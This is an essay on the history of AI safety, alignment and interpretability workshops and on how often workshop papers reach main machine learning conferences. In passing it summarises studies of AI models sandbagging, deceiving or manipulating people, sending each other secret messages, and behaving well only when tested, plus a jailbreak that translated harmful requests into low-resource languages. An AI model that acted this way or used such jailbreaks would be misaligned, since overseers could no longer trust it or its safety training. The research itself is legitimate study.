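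The question most typical of the forums was whose values an AI should have. Eliezer Yudkowsky had long ago suggested that it should pursue what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Hobbhahn, Eric Landgrebe and Elizabeth Barnes tested the appeal of a related idea by surveying about 1,000 workers in the United States. Respondents disagreed strongly about questions such as abortion, and many said they would keep their positions even if their beliefs about relevant facts changed, such as whether a fetus is conscious.

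Most nevertheless favoured letting society settle such questions through a process of reflection, such as democracy or a debate between well-meaning experts, even when told that the process had gone against their own view. Hobbhahn and his co-authors take this as evidence that people might accept an AI aligned to a procedure rather than to anyone's present beliefs. They then ran a second survey designed to overturn the result, and support weakened when, for example, the decision-makers held moral or political views opposite to the respondent's.

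## 2023 to 2026: SoLaR, specialised safety workshops and new main-track routes

A year after the ML Safety Workshop offered prizes for discussing existential risk, a different team organised a workshop to bring safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability. The workshop, Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR), met at NeurIPS in December 2023 and December 2024, then moved to COLM, a newer conference on language models, in October 2025. Meanwhile, interpretability researchers started their own workshop, and ICML and NeurIPS opened tracks for position papers, which had mostly gone to workshops until then.

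### Safety and fairness in one workshop

Fairness and accountability researchers mostly study harms that AI systems already cause, such as repeating stereotypes about women and minorities. Some of them complain that talk of human extinction draws attention away from these harms. Safety researchers tend to reply that more capable systems could do far more damage. By 2023, though, both groups were running experiments on the same few language models.

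Twelve people organised the first meeting, according to NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023). The first listed is Usman Anwar, then a doctoral student. The team probably leaned towards safety. David Krueger had helped organise Aligned AI in 2017, Samuel Bowman had co-written the negative result on debate at the ML Safety Workshop, and Xin Cynthia Chen had helped run SafeAI and AISafety. Su Lin Blodgett, by contrast, specialised in the biases of language technology.

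Six of the twelve 2023 organisers of NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* workshop returned in 2024. The newcomers included Yejin Choi, who had given an invited talk in 2023, and Maarten Sap, both established language researchers interested in social norms and bias. The 2024 organisers also said more directly than the 2023 team that they wanted the safety community to talk to the "FATE" community (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics), and technical researchers to talk to people in policy.

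The 2024 SoLaR panel debated whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing more capable and more general language models. The panellists included Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote a well-known paper on the harms of large language models (SoLaR, 2024). The question was a good choice because someone could oppose that pursuit for either community's reasons.

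A team as broad as SoLaR's would be harder to assemble today, because NeurIPS introduced a limit of eight organisers per workshop for 2026 and SoLaR had twelve.

### Sixty papers from 2023

SoLaR accepted 60 papers in 2023 and 71 in 2024. The programmes don't include the number of submissions, so the acceptance rates are unknown. Sorting the 2023 papers by their abstracts gives a rough picture of who came:

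| Subject | Papers | Of which spotlights |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability | 23 (38%) | 8 |
| Bias, fairness and representation | 12 (20%) | 2 |
| Reliability and general evaluation | 12 (20%) | 2 |
| Security and privacy | 9 (15%) | 3 |
| Governance | 4 (7%) | 1 |

By 2023 the word "alignment" had changed meaning, so its much larger share isn't directly comparable with the 15% at the ML Safety Workshop. Many machine learning researchers were using it for any training that makes a chatbot follow human preferences. Several of the 23 papers offer more efficient or more stable ways of doing that, which doesn't require any view on superintelligence.

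Both communities came, but they hardly wrote together. Only David Emerson has papers in both of the first two rows, and his paper in the first row presents software for studying large models. A first meeting could hardly have produced joint papers already, so the small overlap reflects how far apart the two groups were at the start. The organisers gave spotlights, which marked papers they wanted to highlight, to eight of the 23 alignment papers and two of the 12 fairness papers. With numbers this small, that difference could easily be chance.

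### Papers with something for both sides

In the best paper at the 2023 meeting, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach tested GPT-4 in languages with few written resources, in which developers do little safety training. They translated harmful English requests into these languages, and GPT-4 gave help towards the harmful goal 79% of the time, about the same success rate as the best purpose-built attacks. The same requests succeeded much less often in more widely used languages. The lack of safety training had been a fairness problem that mainly hurt speakers of the less-resourced languages, but it had become a safety risk for every user because anyone can use a public translation service.

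Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell asked what a chatbot learns when the people training it disagree. Developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of replies, much as Christiano's team did with video clips in 2017. Siththaranjan and his co-authors proved that this method amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each reply by how often it beats the others, regardless of how strongly people feel.

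In an invented example, everyone values reply B at 0. Of 100 people, 60 slightly prefer reply A and value it at 1, while the other 40 find it offensive and value it at −10.

average value of A: (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × −10) = −3.4

average value of B: 0

A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to give A, even though B is much better on average. A fairness researcher would see this as a majority overriding a minority, and an alignment researcher as a faulty reward function. The rule also gives people a reason to lie, because they can help their favourite reply by marking down its strongest rival. Siththaranjan and his co-authors propose estimating a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range indicates disagreement. Chatbots trained this way were less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training.

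"Prompt Risk Control", by Thomas Zollo and five co-authors, was also useful to both groups. It is about how to choose a prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. Suppose a company scores a medical chatbot's replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (dangerous). With the first prompt, the replies average 0.05, but the worst 5% average 0.8. With the second, the replies average 0.07 and the worst 5% average 0.2. A company that looked only at the averages would choose the first prompt, and its chatbot would occasionally give dangerous advice.

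Zollo and his co-authors let the company choose by the worst replies instead, or by how unequal the quality is from one group of users to another. Because a lucky sample can flatter a prompt, they also replace the measured score with an upper limit on the true one. For a plain average over n replies, a standard limit of this kind is:

true average ≤ measured average + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The limit on the true average holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With 500 replies and δ at 0.05, the margin is about 0.055, so a measured average of 0.05 means a true average of at most about 0.105. The limit assumes that future users will resemble the test sample. Zollo and his co-authors extend their method to cases where future users differ from the sample, which matters for a chatbot sold to the public.

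Hannah Rose Kirk and three co-authors compared the word "alignment" to what post-structuralist theorists call an empty signifier, a term that people unite around while each gives it a different meaning. They asked researchers to state which aspects of a model's behaviour they care about and who decided what those aspects mean. The organisers invited Kirk back as a speaker in 2024.

### Forum questions, with and without experiments

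The 2023 paper most like a forum post was Jan Kulveit's "Bridging Predictive Minds", which has one author and no experiments. Its abstract refers to the idea of language models as "simulators", which had spread from a LessWrong post the year before. Kulveit prefers to describe the models with active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a mind tries to reduce the gap between what it predicts and what it perceives. It can do this by changing its predictions or by acting on the world. For example, someone who expects a warm room and feels cold can revise the expectation or turn on the heating.

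Language models reduce their errors during training by improving their predictions. Kulveit argues that they otherwise fit the theory, but lack a tight loop between acting on the world and perceiving the results. If that loop closed, models might become more aware of themselves and start to reduce their errors by changing the world as well. The idea is similar to the one in Krueger's SafeML paper, which Krueger's team had tested in small experiments. Kulveit's paper had no experiments, so reviewers could judge only whether the analogy was coherent.

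Another worry raised on the forums was that a model that knows when someone is testing it could behave well only during tests. Rudolf Laine, Alexander Meinke and Owain Evans showed how to measure this kind of knowledge. They wrote one set of questions on whether a model can tell how it can influence the world, and another on whether it can tell which stage of its life, such as training, testing or public use, a piece of text comes from. In 2023 only the most capable models did better than chance. Telling a model that it was a language model raised its score on the first set by 9 to 21 percentage points but had mixed effects on the second.

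In 2024, at least six of SoLaR's 71 papers were of this kind, covering models that hide their abilities, deceive or manipulate people, or send each other secret messages. Forum authors had argued about such behaviour for years without a system to test it on. By 2024 they had models to test, and SoLaR's reviewers would expect them to run those tests.

Several alignment authors from the earlier workshops also published at SoLaR. Nandi Schoots, who had presented at SafeAI in 2021, co-wrote two SoLaR papers in 2023 and one in 2024. David Lindner, who had co-written a critique of impact penalties for SafeAI, co-wrote a SoLaR paper in 2024. José Hernández-Orallo, one of SafeAI's original organisers, co-wrote a 2023 SoLaR paper proposing an international body to evaluate AI risks. SafeAI had held its last known meeting ten months before the first SoLaR.

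### Separate reviewers, and the move to COLM

In SoLaR's *Call for Papers* (2024), the organisers asked for anonymous papers of up to five pages, promised at least two reviewers for each, and allowed 25 days from deadline to decision. Authors could see their reviews and could submit the same paper to NeurIPS 2024 or ICLR 2025. They could also use ICLR's template, so the organisers evidently expected that some papers were already being prepared for that conference.

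The organisers divided submissions into a technical track and a sociotechnical track for philosophy, law and policy, each with its own reviewers. They welcomed position papers in both. This suited forum authors who wrote about concepts, because a philosopher was less likely to ask for an experiment. But it fitted poorly with SoLaR's aim of having the two groups meet. Policy papers went to policy reviewers and training methods to machine learning reviewers, so neither group got written criticism from the other, and they would have to meet at the posters instead.

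Organisers submitting to their own workshop remained a problem despite double-blind review. A 2024 paper on a tool for moderating harmful requests had ten authors, including Choi, Sap and two other organisers. Alan Chan co-wrote three of the 2023 papers, one of them with Krueger.

The third SoLaR met in Montreal on 10 October 2025 with nearly the same rules. SoLaR (2025) lists a talk called "Alignment is Not Enough" by David Duvenaud, an organiser of the 2016 and 2017 alignment workshops. The talk was about institutions and states seeking power after AGI arrives, a subject on which safety and accountability researchers might well agree.

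Later that year NeurIPS hosted a different workshop with much the same purpose, Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models, at its Mexico City site. According to the summary from NeurIPS (2025), its organisers promised an interdisciplinary forum on ethical and inclusive research. SoLaR does not appear among the 2026 workshops at ICML or NeurIPS, and there was no sign of a fourth meeting elsewhere by early October 2026. SoLaR's organisers may have stopped running it, or a conference may have turned them down.

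### Interpretability gets its own workshop

Interpretability had always appeared on the same programme as other safety subjects. At SoLaR in 2023, two papers on where a behaviour originates inside a model reached rather different conclusions.

James Campbell, Phillip Guo and Richard Ren instructed Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, to lie. Three methods pointed to the same five layers of the network as the most important for lying. They got the lying model to answer honestly by altering 46 attention heads, less than 1% of the total. The result held for four prompts.

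Tony Wang and three co-authors asked a smaller model from the same family to complete a factual statement truthfully, but forbade it to use the correct answer. They split the model into 1,057 components and found that 41 of them (4%) were enough to suppress the answer. These 41 worked in quite different ways, and many relied on faulty rules of thumb, one of which the researchers designed an attack to exploit. They took their results as a sign that advanced systems will be hard to interpret.

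Seven months later, on 27 July 2024, the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) took place in Vienna. Mechanistic interpretability means using a network's internal numbers to work out what algorithm it runs. The workshop accepted 93 papers, more than SoLaR did in either year. Three of its seven organisers were established academics or research fellows: Max Tegmark of MIT, Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University and Fazl Barez of Oxford. Neel Nanda worked at Google DeepMind, Atticus Geiger worked at a research group called Pr(Ai)²R, and Lawrence Chan and Kayo Yin were doctoral students at Berkeley.

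The organisers of the ICML 2024 mechanistic interpretability workshop said that industry and academic researchers had been working in separate circles, with slightly different notation and terms. Researchers on the forums were arguably a third circle. The Alignment Forum post *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024* (2024) announced the workshop and described it as a "lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy. On this view, the workshop confirmed academic respect that interpretability researchers had already earned. Alignment researchers did not have that respect when "Corrigibility" went to AAAI in 2015.

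The notice invited forum readers to submit software, negative results, explanations of other people's work and position pieces. The call for papers gave "what is a feature?" as an example of a question a position piece might clarify. The workshop was otherwise conventional. Reviewers judged anonymous papers of four or eight pages on originality, technical strength and relevance, and decisions were due 25 days after the deadline. The cash prizes totalled $1,750, compared with the $100,000 on offer in 2022.

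Anyone without a university or company email address could wait up to two weeks for OpenReview to approve an account, which affected forum authors more than academics. Submissions closed on 29 May, and the organisers advised people without such an address to register by 14 May. An independent researcher who saw the announcement a week before the deadline might have been too late to submit.

The workshop grew quickly. According to ICML's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, its second meeting, at NeurIPS in 2025, drew over 600 people, compared with about 100 at SafeML in 2019. For the third, at ICML in Seoul in July 2026, the organisers planned a debate between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches". Roughly, researchers on the ambitious side hope for a full account of how a network works, while the pragmatists want partial insights that are useful now. The two papers on Llama had already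 given each side some support.

The organisers also reversed their rule on papers that a conference had already accepted. They refused such papers in 2024, but in Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) they welcomed papers from the ICML main conference, alongside work under review at NeurIPS. Anyone who counts how many of the 2026 workshop papers appear in a main track will therefore have to check which acceptance came first.

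### The programmes for 2026

Other branches of safety also have their own workshops now. ICML held one on technical AI governance in 2025, and its 2026 list includes one called "Technical AI Governance Research". Technical AI governance covers tools for making and enforcing AI rules, such as ways to check what a company has trained. ICML's 2026 list also has workshops on pluralistic alignment, which deals with conflicting human values, and on the safety and security of agents.

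Such a series is not guaranteed a place on the programme. Neu and Paquette sometimes had to choose between a returning workshop and a new group's proposal on the same subject, and they decided case by case. They also limited the number of workshops on a fashionable topic. At least 60 of the 247 proposals they received had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, and they accepted only a handful of those to leave room for other subjects.

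An actionable interpretability workshop, for research that leads to practical improvements in models, is due to meet at COLM in San Francisco on 9 October 2026. Actionable Interpretability Workshop's *Workshop on Actionable Interpretability@COLM 2026* (2026) names Tal Haklay, a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, first among its organisers. The next NeurIPS workshops follow in December, and at least nine of the 102 bear on safety:

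| Subject | Workshops at NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Interpretability as a Science (Sydney); Interpreting Agent Behavior (Sydney); Interpretability for Discovery (Atlanta) |
| Agents | Agents in the Wild (Sydney); Who Verifies the Agents? (Sydney) |
| Evaluation | Trustworthy AI Evaluation (Sydney); Can We Trust the Judge? (Atlanta) |
| Security | Foundations of Language Model Security (Paris) |
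| Alignment | Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems (Sydney) |

None of the 102 workshops has a title that covers AI safety as a whole. A researcher with an interpretability experiment can now choose among specialised workshops with reviewers who know the earlier work. A researcher with a new problem that fits no established branch is worse off than in 2019 or 2022, when a general safety workshop would have considered it. The three sites divide the audience further, since few people will travel between Sydney and Atlanta during a single weekend.

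### Position papers in the main conferences

ICML opened a track for position papers in 2024, with a deadline of 1 February. *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* (Wagstaff, 2023) lists an argument for or against a research priority as an example of a suitable submission. Many forum posts on alignment make this kind of argument. Unlike most workshop papers, accepted position papers count as conference publications.

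The review criteria also look favourable to alignment papers. For 2025, ICML told reviewers to ask whether a paper made a compelling case that deserved more attention, even if they disagreed with it, and said that controversial topics were welcome. An author who thinks AI could end humanity therefore no longer has to convince a sceptical reviewer of this. The paper still has to meet ICML's normal standards for evidence, reasoning and credit to earlier work, and many forum posts would not meet them.

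ICML published 73 position papers and 3,260 main-track papers in 2025, according to ICML (2025). The main track accepted 27% of submissions, but there is no matching figure for position papers.

NeurIPS copied the idea in 2025 and was far more selective. *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025) reported 657 submissions. Withdrawals and early rejections left 496, of which the chairs accepted 40 (NeurIPS, 2025). That is 8% of the papers considered and 6% of those submitted. At the main track's acceptance rate of 24.5%, the chairs would have accepted about 120 of the 496.

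The chairs said they wanted to give each accepted author more help reaching a wide audience, and admitted that some papers with high scores had missed out. They also replaced authors' written replies to reviewers with a survey for authors, citing research that replies can be biased and can expose reviewers to bullying. The chairs then ran late because many reviewers didn't finish their work or stopped responding, and some authors missed the deadlines for other conferences while they waited.

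For 2026, the organisers planned to bring the track's standards and timetable closer to those of the rest of the conference and to accept a broader range of papers (NeurIPS, 2026). This may well raise the acceptance rate, but no 2026 figure seems to be public yet.

### Have the new tracks replaced workshops?

For some forum-style papers, the new main-track routes offer a better result than a workshop could, because someone who argues that the field should change its priorities can now get a formal publication and a large audience. "AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work", by Sanchaita Hazra, Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder and Tuhin Chakrabarty, was among the papers that ICML chose for talks in 2025, as listed in dblp's *42nd ICML 2025* (2025). It makes the kind of argument about priorities that the track's founders had in mind.

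However, the tracks are small, and together they published 113 papers in 2025 across all of machine learning. The first interpretability workshop alone accepted 93 papers, and SoLaR accepted 71 in the same year.

Position paper tracks also suit only one kind of forum-style paper. ICML describes a position paper as an argument about what should be done, usually with a wider scope than any single research area. In 2025, the NeurIPS chairs turned down some good papers because they required specialised knowledge or focused on technical methods. "Corrigibility" would probably have been turned down for both reasons. It urges people to work on the shutdown problem, but most of it is definitions and theorems about one kind of agent. Kulveit's paper on active inference offers a way of understanding language models and recommends little. Both papers define a problem or a concept, as much alignment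 writing on the forums does, and a workshop is still the more natural place for that.

AAAI opened a special track on AI alignment at its 2025 conference, for full technical papers that appear in its proceedings. "Corrigibility", which has short theorems about a shutdown button, had appeared at an AAAI workshop ten years earlier. A similar paper could now go to the special track and be reviewed by people who had chosen the subject.

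## How often workshop papers reached a main conference, and what the workshops contributed

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many machine learning workshop papers later reach a main conference, for safety workshops or any others. Such a count would give only limited evidence of what the workshops contributed. A high rate would suggest that they gave alignment authors a way into the main conferences, and a low rate would suggest that most of the work stopped at the workshops.

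### What researchers have counted

The closest study is from another field, human-computer interaction. *Tracking the follow-up of work in progress papers* examines whether preliminary conference posters, which are easier to get accepted than full papers, later become full papers.

*Author-Based Analysis of Conference versus Journal Publication in Computer Science* (2018) cites a survey of 200 computer science papers, in which authors had extended or republished about 26% of conference papers in journals, and a similar figure of 30% for computer vision. We can infer little about workshops from these rates, because computer scientists with a conference paper already have the publication that matters most, while those with only a workshop paper still have a good reason to publish at a main conference.

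Jagielski writes in *What is the relationship between conference and workshop papers?* that authors in machine learning privacy and security most often send preliminary work to a workshop and a full version to a conference later. Some work never goes beyond the workshop. He and his co-authors left one of their papers there because, after ChatGPT came out, it would have needed more experiments to interest a conference. Other authors send a workshop the short version of a paper they have already submitted to a conference or had accepted by one. He gives no numbers, so it is unclear how large a share "most often" means.

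A workshop paper can also be well cited without being published anywhere else. "Corrigibility" is the best example from alignment. In language research, where workshops publish formal proceedings, *The State of NLP Literature* (2019) found that workshop papers were cited somewhat more than papers at conferences below the top tier.

### Nine alignment papers from 2019

SafeAI 2019 would be a good programme to count because dblp lists all of it, including 12 session papers, nine posters and an invited talk by Peter Eckersley. Excluding the talk, which was invited rather than selected by review, leaves 21 papers, five of them on alignment by a generous reading of the titles. No one appears to have tracked whether the 21 papers reached later venues, so the rate can't be calculated for the full set or for the alignment papers. Even with that data, one alignment paper reaching a main conference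 would change the alignment rate by 20 percentage points, so the result would be weak evidence about alignment papers.

More is known about nine other alignment papers from that year, the five at SafeML and the four in the AISafety session in Macao. In the table, a later paper counts as the same paper if it has nearly the same content and authors, and as an extension if it develops the same method and shares at least one author. Only the main tracks of the five large conferences count, which excludes the AIES version of "Conservative Agency".

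| Programme | Alignment papers | Same paper | Extension | Arguable extension | None found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeML | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| AISafety session in Macao | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The NeurIPS 2020 paper on attainable utility preservation extended a workshop paper. Krakovna's paper at the same conference, which replaced her penalty with a reward, arguably did too. The rate is therefore one in nine (11%), or two in nine (22%) if Krakovna's paper counts. With so few papers, a true rate of 5% or of 40% could plausibly have produced either result. Nobody seems to have traced the 30 near-term papers at SafeML or the other 16 papers in Macao, so we can't say whether alignment papers did better or worse than the others at those workshops.

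A count of workshop papers that reached a main conference depends heavily on how the papers are matched. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, linked ICLR submissions to citation records by looking for similar titles dated within two years of each other. That works for finding the same paper, but it would miss both of the best candidates for conversion in alignment. Krakovna's two titles share only the words "side effects", and Armstrong and Leike's 2016 workshop paper became an IJCAI paper more than three years later, under a different title. Matching by author is not completely reliable either, because only 62% of a conference paper's authors stayed on for an extended version, according to *Author-Based Analysis*.

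Papers rejected from a main track provide a useful comparison. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired NeurIPS 2014, traced the 1,264 papers it rejected (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). They looked for a similar title with the same contact author and found 680 of the papers. Of these, 427 had appeared in another venue (34% of all the rejected papers), 177 were only on arXiv, and 76 were standalone PDFs.

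Cortes and Lawrence's figures add up to 147 rejected NeurIPS papers, or 12%, that later appeared at the five large conferences: 72 at AAAI, 33 at ICML, 15 at a later NeurIPS, 14 at IJCAI and 13 at ICLR. The nine alignment papers did about as well, but the comparison is rough. Cortes and Lawrence's rule would have missed papers with new titles, and the rejected papers' authors had thought their work was ready for a main track from the start. AAAI's share is large partly because its deadline fell six days after NeurIPS sent out its decisions.

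### How much easier a workshop is

Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) puts typical acceptance rates at 60 to 70% for workshops at the leading machine learning conferences and 20 to 30% for their main tracks. The company had an interest in describing workshop standards fairly, because a workshop had just accepted its machine-written paper. Other figures are similar. SafeAI accepted 57 to 67% of its submissions in some form, and Huang gives 26 to 33% for the ICLR main track from 2017 to 2025.

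These rates probably understate the gap. Main-track submissions are mostly finished papers that their authors thought might be accepted, while workshops also attract half-finished projects and short position papers.

Sakana AI's experiment illustrates the difference more directly. The researchers gave their system, The AI Scientist-v2, a broad topic, and it generated a hypothesis, wrote and ran the experiment code, analysed the results and wrote the whole paper. The researchers picked the three papers they considered best and sent them, unedited, to an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which welcomes negative results. The conference and the workshop's organisers had agreed to this. Reviewers knew that three of the 43 submissions were machine-written but not which three.

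One of the three papers, which reported a failed attempt to improve how neural networks combine what they have learnt, got scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold and, Sakana AI later said, higher than the scores of 55% of the human-written papers. The other two papers fell below the threshold.

The title of Sakana AI's announcement claims too much, because the paper was never published. The company withdrew it after the reviews, as agreed beforehand, so the organisers never made the final decision and could still have rejected it. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* also overstates the outcome slightly by reporting the paper as accepted.

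Sakana AI's researchers then reviewed all three papers as if for the ICLR main track and concluded that none was good enough, so at least one seems to have met the workshop's standard but not the main conference's. The researchers also found citation mistakes, including one that credited a well-known type of network to Ian Goodfellow in 2016 instead of its inventors in 1997.

The experiment doesn't show that the workshop would accept any paper. The workshop accepted one of the system's three papers, whereas an ordinary author could expect two in three to be accepted, although three papers are far too few to be sure of a difference. The system also relied on models such as GPT-4o, and newer ones might do better.

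For a forum author, the lesson is that a paper can pass a workshop's review without being close to main-track standard.

### How much luck a main-track paper needs

The main track is a harder test, but its results also depend heavily on who does the reviewing. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of the NeurIPS submissions to two separate committees, neither of which saw the other's decisions. For the 166 papers that completed the process, the decisions were:

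| | First committee accepts | First committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Second committee accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Second committee rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers (26%). Each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Cortes and Lawrence warn that, because so few papers were accepted, the true overlap could be from about 38% to a little over 60%.

The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23%). Each committee accepted about 22.7% of its papers. If they had picked papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on:

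2 × 0.227 × 0.773 ≈ 35%

So the committees did better than chance, but not by a huge margin. Once again, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted (50.6%). The 23% figure may slightly understate the disagreement, because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27%.

The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that making the conference more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary.

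No one seems to have tested whether a second group of reviewers would choose the same papers for a workshop. In such a test, a workshop could look more consistent than the main track simply because it accepts a larger share of submissions. If a workshop accepted 65% of submissions at random, a second draw would reject only about 35% of the papers chosen in the first, compared with 50.6% at NeurIPS.

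Noise in the main track affects conversion in a way that is easy to overlook, because authors can try again. Take a borderline paper with a 25% chance at each attempt. Its chance of getting in at least once in three attempts is:

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%

This is too generous for most papers, since a paper that one committee considers hopeless will probably seem so to the next. But Beygelzimer and colleagues estimate that even a randomly chosen rejected paper would have had a 15% chance of being accepted by the other committee. *Position* (2025), which calls for a conference track devoted to refutations, gives an extreme example. A paper that won a best paper award at ICLR 2025 had been rejected by NeurIPS the year before, according to its senior author, who said that its key contributions had not changed significantly.

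The share of workshop papers that reach a main conference depends partly on how persistent their authors are. A doctoral student who needs main-track papers to get a job will keep resubmitting. A researcher at MIRI, or an independent researcher living on grants, can put the paper online after one rejection or never submit it. I expect this alone to lower the rate for forum authors, even if their papers were just as good.

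Main-track acceptance is not a reliable sign that a paper mattered, either. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2014. They found a weak correlation among the rejected papers, which suggests that reviewers are better at spotting weak work than at picking out important work. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Huang found that accepted and rejected ICLR papers had almost the same influence on the direction of later research, though his measure uses only citations between ICLR submissions.

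### Why a later acceptance doesn't show that the workshop helped

Even if we had a good count and found that workshop papers reached the main track far more often than papers the workshop had rejected, the workshop might have made no difference.

A hypothetical workshop receives 200 submissions, 80 strong and 120 weaker. Half of the strong papers and a tenth of the weaker ones will eventually reach a main track, whatever the workshop does. Its reviewers accept 70 of the strong papers and 60 of the weaker ones, or 65% overall.

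| | Strong | Weaker | Later in a main track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the workshop | 70 | 60 | 35 + 6 = 41 of 130 (32%) |
| Rejected by the workshop | 10 | 60 | 5 + 6 = 11 of 70 (16%) |

Accepted papers succeed twice as often as rejected ones, even though the workshop has helped nobody. The reviewers picked more of the papers that were going to succeed anyway. If we could compare only strong papers, the difference would disappear, because half of them succeed whether the workshop accepts or rejects them.

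A venue's record also partly reflects what authors choose to send there. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) points out that researchers who expect a paper to have little impact may choose a less competitive conference. This self-selection affected the safety workshops in both directions, since they attracted main-track rejects as well as early versions of ambitious papers.

For some papers, the workshop came too late to matter. Two papers from the 2022 ML Safety Workshop, one by Skalse and Abate and one by Wang's team, reached a main conference. Both were very probably under main-track review already, so any estimate of what the workshop contributed should exclude them.

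Failed submissions are much harder to see than successful ones. *PaperScorer* (2026) notes that NeurIPS, ICML and COLM post only accepted papers on OpenReview, whereas ICLR also posts rejected ones. A workshop paper that NeurIPS rejected therefore can't be distinguished on OpenReview from one that was never submitted there. This doesn't change the conversion rate, since both count as having no later version, but it hides the reason for a low rate. Reviewers may have been hostile to alignment, or authors may not have cared about the main track.

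### What a fair comparison would need

Data on the papers that workshops rejected are missing. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) shows what data on rejected papers can look like for a main track. It uses 21,857 ICLR submissions linked to later publication records, including 10,625 rejected papers with at least two reviewers' scores. It treats withdrawn papers separately, because authors who withdraw after seeing the reviews are in a different position from those who wait and are rejected.

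A similar study of a safety workshop would go roughly like this:

1. Get the full list of submissions from the organisers, including rejected papers and every score.
2. Remove any paper that was already under review at a main conference, or accepted by one, when the workshop decided.
3. Compare papers that only just got in with papers that only just missed, since these should be of similar quality.
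4. Search for later versions of both groups, using the same matching rule and allowing the same number of years.

Even with willing organisers, there would be too few papers. Suppose acceptance by the workshop really raised a paper's chance of reaching a main track from 20% to 30%, which would be a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level of significance, a researcher would need about this many papers in each group:

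(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

SafeAI rejected 54 papers in the three years for which totals are known, and only some of those were close to the acceptance threshold. Several of the newer, larger workshops would have to pool their records to provide a larger sample of borderline papers.

A trial in which a conference accepted papers at random would be better still, but *Citation Analysis* notes that, unfortunately, nobody can run one. The NeurIPS experiments came surprisingly close. In 2021 two committees reviewed the same set of papers, and the chairs accepted almost any that either committee liked, which let in 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected. A workshop could do something similar by choosing among its borderline papers at random, and accepting a few weak ones would harm it less than it would harm NeurIPS.

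Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2018) used the 2012 cancellation of a large political science conference to estimate the effect of presenting there. They concluded that presenting raised a paper's chance of being cited by five percentage points over four years. This is evidence that meetings can have some effect of their own, but the study measured citations in another discipline, not whether workshops help papers get into NeurIPS.

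### What authors and organisers gained

Authors often give modest reasons for going to workshops. Jagielski mentions early feedback, the chance to show work to a particular community and, twice, an excuse to attend the conference. Attending is useful for someone whose colleagues are all on a forum.

Organisers had larger aims. For SafeAI 2019, CSER repeated its claim that such workshops embed safety in the wider field and give authors somewhere to publish. The workshop did give authors somewhere to publish, since its papers appeared in a citable volume. Whether it helped embed safety in the wider field is much harder to test. A best paper award for work on backdoor attacks supports that claim only weakly, because security researchers already had a place in the field.

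There is little evidence that the workshops gave authors useful feedback. Ryan Carey thanked his anonymous reviewers at SafeML. Some authors, including Armstrong's and Mancuso's teams, thanked people by name for help with their ideas, but these were mostly other alignment researchers whom they could have reached without a workshop.

Climate researchers have a more deliberate way of turning workshop papers into journal articles. Climate Change AI, a non-profit, runs workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR. Through *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning*, the journal EDS invites full-paper versions of accepted abstracts, which must still pass its standard peer review. The journal also lists the articles that came out of the workshops, so it would be fairly easy to count how many workshop papers it went on to publish.

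### Is the credit too cheap?

A sceptic could say that the safety workshops let a small movement give its own work academic credentials. On this view, friendly organisers choose friendly reviewers, who spend an hour or two on a paper, and an argument from a forum then counts as "peer-reviewed".

This criticism is partly right, because reviewing was light nearly everywhere and an overstated abstract like Carey's could get through. The charge that reviewers were friendly applies much more to SafeML, where several leading alignment researchers were reviewers, than to SafeAI. Sympathetic reviewers can also be useful, because someone who shares an author's premises may well be the only reviewer who can find a mistake in the proof.

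Workshops are usually defended as places for early work. Sakana AI describes workshop papers as typically preliminary and less refined than conference papers, and nobody should expect main-track reviewing of a four-page paper in three weeks. This seems a good defence of the workshops, but it is a poor defence of an author who lists a workshop paper under "NeurIPS" without saying that it appeared at a workshop.

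Workshop acceptance deserves little weight, and readers might also give main-track acceptance somewhat less than they do now. Cortes and Lawrence, who had run a main track, concluded by warning against judging researchers by their number of top-conference papers, particularly early in their careers, when one lucky or unlucky committee decision makes the most difference.
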